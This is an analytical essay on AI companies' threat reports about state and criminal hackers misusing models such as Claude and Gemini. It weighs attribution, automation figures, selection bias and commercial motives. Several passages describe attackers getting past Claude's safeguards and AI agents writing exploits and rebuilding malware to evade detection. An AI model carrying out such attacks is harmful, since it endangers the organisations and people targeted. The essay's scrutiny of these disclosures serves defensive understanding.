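Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had identified the group. On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China routinely denies such charges, but this time the public had seen no evidence for them.

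Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. Besides the shared infrastructure, the group behaved like earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that would interest the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

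The infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these clues, and the office hours are the weakest. Together, the clues make a Chinese group plausible, but "high confidence" depends on material that only Anthropic and perhaps its partners have seen.

Several commentators found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. There is no direct evidence for that. Chinese groups had already used ChatGPT and Gemini despite the same risk of being noticed, and GTIG had reported the week before that APT41, another Chinese state-backed group, used Gemini for coding help in August. The hackers may simply have chosen Claude Code because they thought it was good at the job.

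### How much of the work Claude did

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but thought outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. The distinction matters because hackers automated scanning and password testing long before language models existed. If Claude mostly started programs that a short script could have started, a figure of 80 to 90% would be true but unimportant.

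Klein conceded much of this. He said people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. Claude also had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before testing them. But he thought the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, so one operator could do far more than before. This estimate of uplift is more useful than the percentage, although Klein did not explain how he arrived at ten.

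The 80 to 90% figure changed meaning as it spread. According to Anthropic's full report, Claude did that share of the "tactical work". In the company's shorter web version, it was the share of "the campaign" that Claude did, and The Wall Street Journal reported it as the share of "the attack" that was automated. Building the framework and choosing the targets are part of a campaign but arguably not part of its tactical work, so the broader versions are stronger claims than the original.

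Anthropic also did not say what it had counted. The two examples with times show how much this matters:

| Way of counting | Finding and exploiting a weakness | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that Anthropic lists | Claude 14, people 2: Claude's share is 88% | Claude 9, people 2: Claude's share is 82% |
| Time spent | Claude's share is 86 to 99% | Claude's share is 86 to 99% |

Counting steps happens to give figures within Anthropic's range, but a step is an arbitrary unit. "Scans target infrastructure" counts as much as "Approves exploitation", and anyone could change the result by splitting or merging steps. Time measures labour better, but it gives no extra weight to the few minutes in which a person decides whether the attack goes ahead.

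Anthropic said it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It quickly corrected its description of the pace. On 14 November it changed the peak given in the web version from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take less than 17 minutes.

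The corrected rate is still too high for a person typing each request, so it is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence that Claude was deciding what to do. A framework that people wrote in advance can also send several requests a second, and Anthropic itself says the framework managed the move from one phase to the next. The group also kept office hours, which casts some doubt on the idea that the attack needed little supervision, because such a system could have continued overnight and through the weekend.

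To check the figure, an outside reviewer would first need to know how Anthropic defined a task and whether it counted building the framework. The reviewer would then need the logs, or a random sample of them, to count how often Claude failed and how often people corrected it. Anthropic could share these in confidence, without publishing any prompts. Even complete logs would omit whatever the operators did outside Claude, so they could support a claim only about Claude's share of the work that Anthropic saw, which may not match its share of the whole campaign.

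Answering Easterly's question also requires knowing how long skilled people would take to do the same work with the same tools but no model. A security firm could test this on a practice network. Klein's estimate of ten people was the closest thing to an answer in November 2025, though Anthropic tried to measure uplift more systematically in its September 2026 report.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

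The report quickly set off a political dispute over AI regulation. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on X that AI was "going to destroy us" unless Congress made regulating it an immediate priority (Axios, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules that favor them. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

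A month before the report, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark defended its policy proposals at the time, arguing in posts that The Decoder described that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

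LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic favoured regulation, it presented the case as a historic first, and its one known error made the attack sound far more dramatic than it was. The case can also be used to argue against open models because, as Just Security pointed out, Anthropic could catch the hackers only because they used a proprietary model.

However, Anthropic did not make that argument in the report. It called for stronger safeguards, more sharing of threat information and more use of AI in defence, and did not propose a law or mention restrictions on open models. Its main example was also embarrassing for a closed-model company, since the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them. LeCun had interests of his own, as Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open models.

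The milder charge, that the report was marketing, is easier to accept. One security consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic ended the report by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that security companies, like AI companies, benefit from talk of AI-powered hacking. Some of the critics work for companies that benefit in this way.

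The research and advisory firm Forrester agreed that such disclosures are marketing but defended them. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, it argued that critics were judging AI companies as if they were the world's best security vendors. It also argued that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, and that security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may miss a real warning.

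Forrester is right about the warning. Defenders could learn from Anthropic's report that an attacker with ordinary tools may now work on many targets at once, and they could prepare for that without indicators of compromise. Forrester's argument about standards is less convincing, because OpenAI is not a security vendor either and had managed an ATT&CK mapping. Anthropic had a dedicated threat-intelligence team, gave the group a number and accused a foreign state with "high confidence". If only an AI company can see what happened, nobody else can catch its mistakes, which is a reason to ask it for more evidence.

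## 2026: more published evidence, and doubts about selection and motive

### Google: from "no breakthrough" to automated exploits

In February, Google's GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". But it could now connect some Gemini use to real attacks. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to search for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

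In May GTIG reported for the first time that criminals had a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script that got past two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. GTIG alerted the software's maker and thought it might have stopped the attack.

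GTIG did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no chats to read and had to infer the use of AI from the script. The code was full of tutorial-style explanations, had the tidy layout and detailed help menus typical of language models, and included a made-up severity score for the flaw. The flaw itself also suggested the use of AI, because the software's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe inputs and can easily miss such a mistake, but a language model can detect that the code doesn't do what its developer meant.

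On these grounds, GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. The evidence that AI helped them exploit it is good, but the evidence that AI helped them find it is weaker, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The argument about scanners shows only that a model could have found it. GTIG still saw no breakthrough in propaganda.

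GTIG's next tracker came out in September. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one of its cases, in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours.

In November GTIG announced that AI-run attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was a server that attackers had left exposed. It held stolen data and a system called exploit_agent. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after an update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The victims would therefore be sites that had not yet installed the update.

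According to GTIG, attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, makes the broader claim that no human was involved at any stage. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and exploring a victim's network, but their presence doesn't show that AI decided when to run them. The attack was a first for Google, but not clearly a first overall. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose agents tested live web applications for flaws and exploited them without supervision.

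The attribution relied on Russian-language comments in the code, which is thin evidence, as GTIG more or less acknowledged by naming no group or state. Otto reports GTIG figures showing that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, but these do not show that AI found any of them. AI also produces a lot of useless material. After updates fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

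The general trend had better outside support. Markovic notes that on 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents test networks for weaknesses. The FBI said attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, defence and other sectors. GTIG said such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect.

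### A Russian group that two companies saw

The most detailed case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026, concerns a Russian espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. From a North African government agency, it took more than 300,000 national identity records.

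To reach some targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It changed their DNS records, which direct a device to the right server, so that guests connected to the group's servers and saw prompts to install malware. Microsoft had described the same method in a July report, under the name CaptiveCrunch. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked CaptiveCrunch to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

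Microsoft's report strongly supports the claim that the hotel attacks happened. It is less useful for checking who carried them out, because Anthropic knew of the report when making its own attribution, which it called "consistent with public reporting". Like Volexity's work on the Chinese phishing group, the report also could not show how much the AI did.

The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until they couldn't. Anthropic's most important conclusion was that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who could once slow an attacker down by publishing a new way to detect its tools. It said attackers could now outpace defenders "at least in theory". That qualification matters because Anthropic gave no figures for how often the rebuilt malware evaded detection in real attacks.

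In the report, Anthropic addressed the main complaint of November 2025 by publishing indicators of compromise (IOCs) for several groups, including IP addresses and Telegram channel identifiers. But file hashes will go out of date even faster if attackers can rebuild their malware automatically.

Anthropic also explained more of its attributions. It placed another group, GTG-10007, in the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of its members as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. With these details, readers could see that "espionage" was too simple a label. The group's automated systems scouted foreign governments, but its members did hands-on hacking only against victims in China.

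Uplift is still hard to judge. Anthropic now assessed it by speed, scale and depth. It reported that one affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a single stolen token (a piece of data that gives access to an account) to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. But Anthropic did not compare these times with how long a skilled crew would take without a model. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed "many skilled operators" a year earlier is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own judgement.

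### Selected cases and missing totals

Anthropic warned that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. It was honest about this selection, but the selection limits what readers can conclude. Its finding that AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of the operations comes from cases it chose partly because they were new. Martin says security experts largely applauded the report, but notes that it has no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic described most of the serious cases it found or one in a hundred.

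The closest Anthropic has come to a broad sample is a June study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. In it, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods, rather than drawing them at random, and did not say how many others Anthropic had banned.

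Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection in some way. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Claude Code was involved in 80% of cases, but its users did not score as riskier than users of the ordinary chatbot.

Guru and colleagues based that comparison on a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. If they had multiplied the three, somebody who built working malware but had no known victim would have scored zero. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second.

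The authors concluded that attackers who use AI are becoming both riskier and more numerous. The data can't show that their number is growing, because the accounts are a chosen subset of an unknown total. The authors concede that better detection and the way they chose accounts may have contributed to the rise in risk. Somebody who lets Claude run an attack probably leaves a fuller record than somebody who asks for one script, so they are more likely to end up in the study. One person can also use many accounts, as the developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case did by opening a new one for every conversation.

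The study is more persuasive on the limits of ATT&CK. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group reported in November 2025, got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk users. The median user used 16 techniques, and several low-risk users used more than 30.

The reason is that a count of techniques works like a checklist. Suppose two attackers both log in to a victim's machine remotely, exploit a weakness in another machine and pack up the stolen files. One asks Claude for a script at each step and runs it by hand, while the other lets Claude choose and carry out all three steps. Both get the same three ticks, because ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that links the steps. Anthropic was talking to MITRE about adding such entries. However, the risk score can't independently confirm that GTG-1002 was exceptional,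 because Anthropic designed the score and made the model's contribution one of its three parts.

The latest major report from each company gives readers different things to check:

| | Anthropic, September | GTIG, November | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | IOCs, including IP addresses and Telegram identifiers | Contents of the attackers' server | Names of a front organisation and a fake persona |
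| ATT&CK mapping | In the separate June study | February's tracker charts cases by stage of attack | ATT&CK covers hacking, not propaganda |
| Attribution | Numbered groups, one of them matched to Midnight Blizzard | A Russian speaker, but no group or state | Russia and Iran, but no specific Russian actor |
| Impact | Uplift in speed, scale and depth | No standard scale exists for hacking | Categories Five and Four on the Breakout Scale |
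| Totals | None for misuse overall | Monthly zero-days, found with or without AI | 30 influence operations exposed so far |

The figures in the last row don't measure how much misuse occurs. OpenAI's 30 could rise if influence operations increased, if the company hired more investigators or if it decided to publish more.

### Cases in which the company is the victim

A company that chooses which cases to publish can choose ones that help its business. OpenAI gave reason to suspect this in June, when it published a report on two sets of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese. Users in the first set wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. They seemed to work for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Users in the second set attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed President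 Trump but not Xi Jinping.

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. That rating may be too low if it covers both campaigns, because Category One is for activity on a single platform and OpenAI also wrote that the first group's posts appeared on several.

OpenAI said it published the report because Chinese operators were "testing narratives against AI infrastructure", which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI's own business also depends on that infrastructure, and the company has an interest in how the public sees opposition to data centres. Part of the report did not concern misuse of ChatGPT. It described a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but none of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked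 them to the tariff campaign mainly because the two sets of accounts shared and quoted the same posts.

There is still a reasonable case for the report. OpenAI pointed to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, which Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had documented. Early warning of a similar campaign against another industry could be useful. OpenAI also called the data-centre debate legitimate and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* observed that OpenAI was not blaming China for the public's dislike of data centres. OpenAI had also published the low rating that allowed the magazine to say the campaigns had achieved "basically nothing".

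The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report, by contrast, reached Category Five and had no obvious connection to the company's business. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) repeats OpenAI's description of it as the "most complex" such attempt. The operators ran a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that much of its output appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. The highest-rated operation OpenAI had disrupted therefore seems to have relied more on people than on AI.

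Google and Anthropic have also used their reports to describe harm to themselves from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. In February GTIG put distillation first in its tracker, ahead of state hackers. It described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google (2026) called distillation "a type of corporate espionage".

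GTIG said it published the case to help other organisations that have their own models recognise such attempts. It also acknowledged that distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk, that it has legitimate uses and that Google sells tools for it. The offence was a breach of Google's terms of service, which may be worth reporting but is a different kind of threat from espionage against a government ministry.

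Anthropic went further in September and named competitors, accusing seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Operators tied to Alibaba allegedly ran the largest effort, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

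Anthropic had a stronger public-interest argument than Google, because it said DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If so, customers' private data went to a company they had not chosen. But Anthropic gains commercially when customers distrust those labs, and outsiders can't check the account numbers. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies the same week. This lends Anthropic's claim some support, but Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so the two accusations may not be fully independent.

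Some of the commercial motives are more ordinary. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the November tracker and advertised Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against such attacks. Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credited Mythos's safeguards. That may well be true, but the result also depends on how well the company looked.

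### Voluntary publication and the law

Publishing can also bring a company bad press. David Agranovich founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on adversarial security at Google. Martin quotes his warning that some coverage of Anthropic's September report would mention that criminals had used Claude but not that the public knew this because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," Agranovich wrote.

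Agranovich works for a company that publishes such reports, so he has an interest in their being received more kindly, but he is right about the incentive. A lab that looks for misuse and describes it gets bad headlines, while one that publishes nothing, like xAI in the Future of Life Institute's survey, avoids them. But labs also get publicity, political influence and sales from their reports, so instead of stopping altogether, they may publish only the cases that suit them, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

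The law does little to prevent this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Harm from a customer's misuse generally counts only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the EU's AI Office about "serious incidents", such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

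Under both laws, companies report to officials, and neither law requires them to publish case studies or disclose how many accounts they have banned and why. GTG-20006's theft of identity records and drone technology would probably fall below California's threshold, so Anthropic could lawfully have told the public nothing about it.
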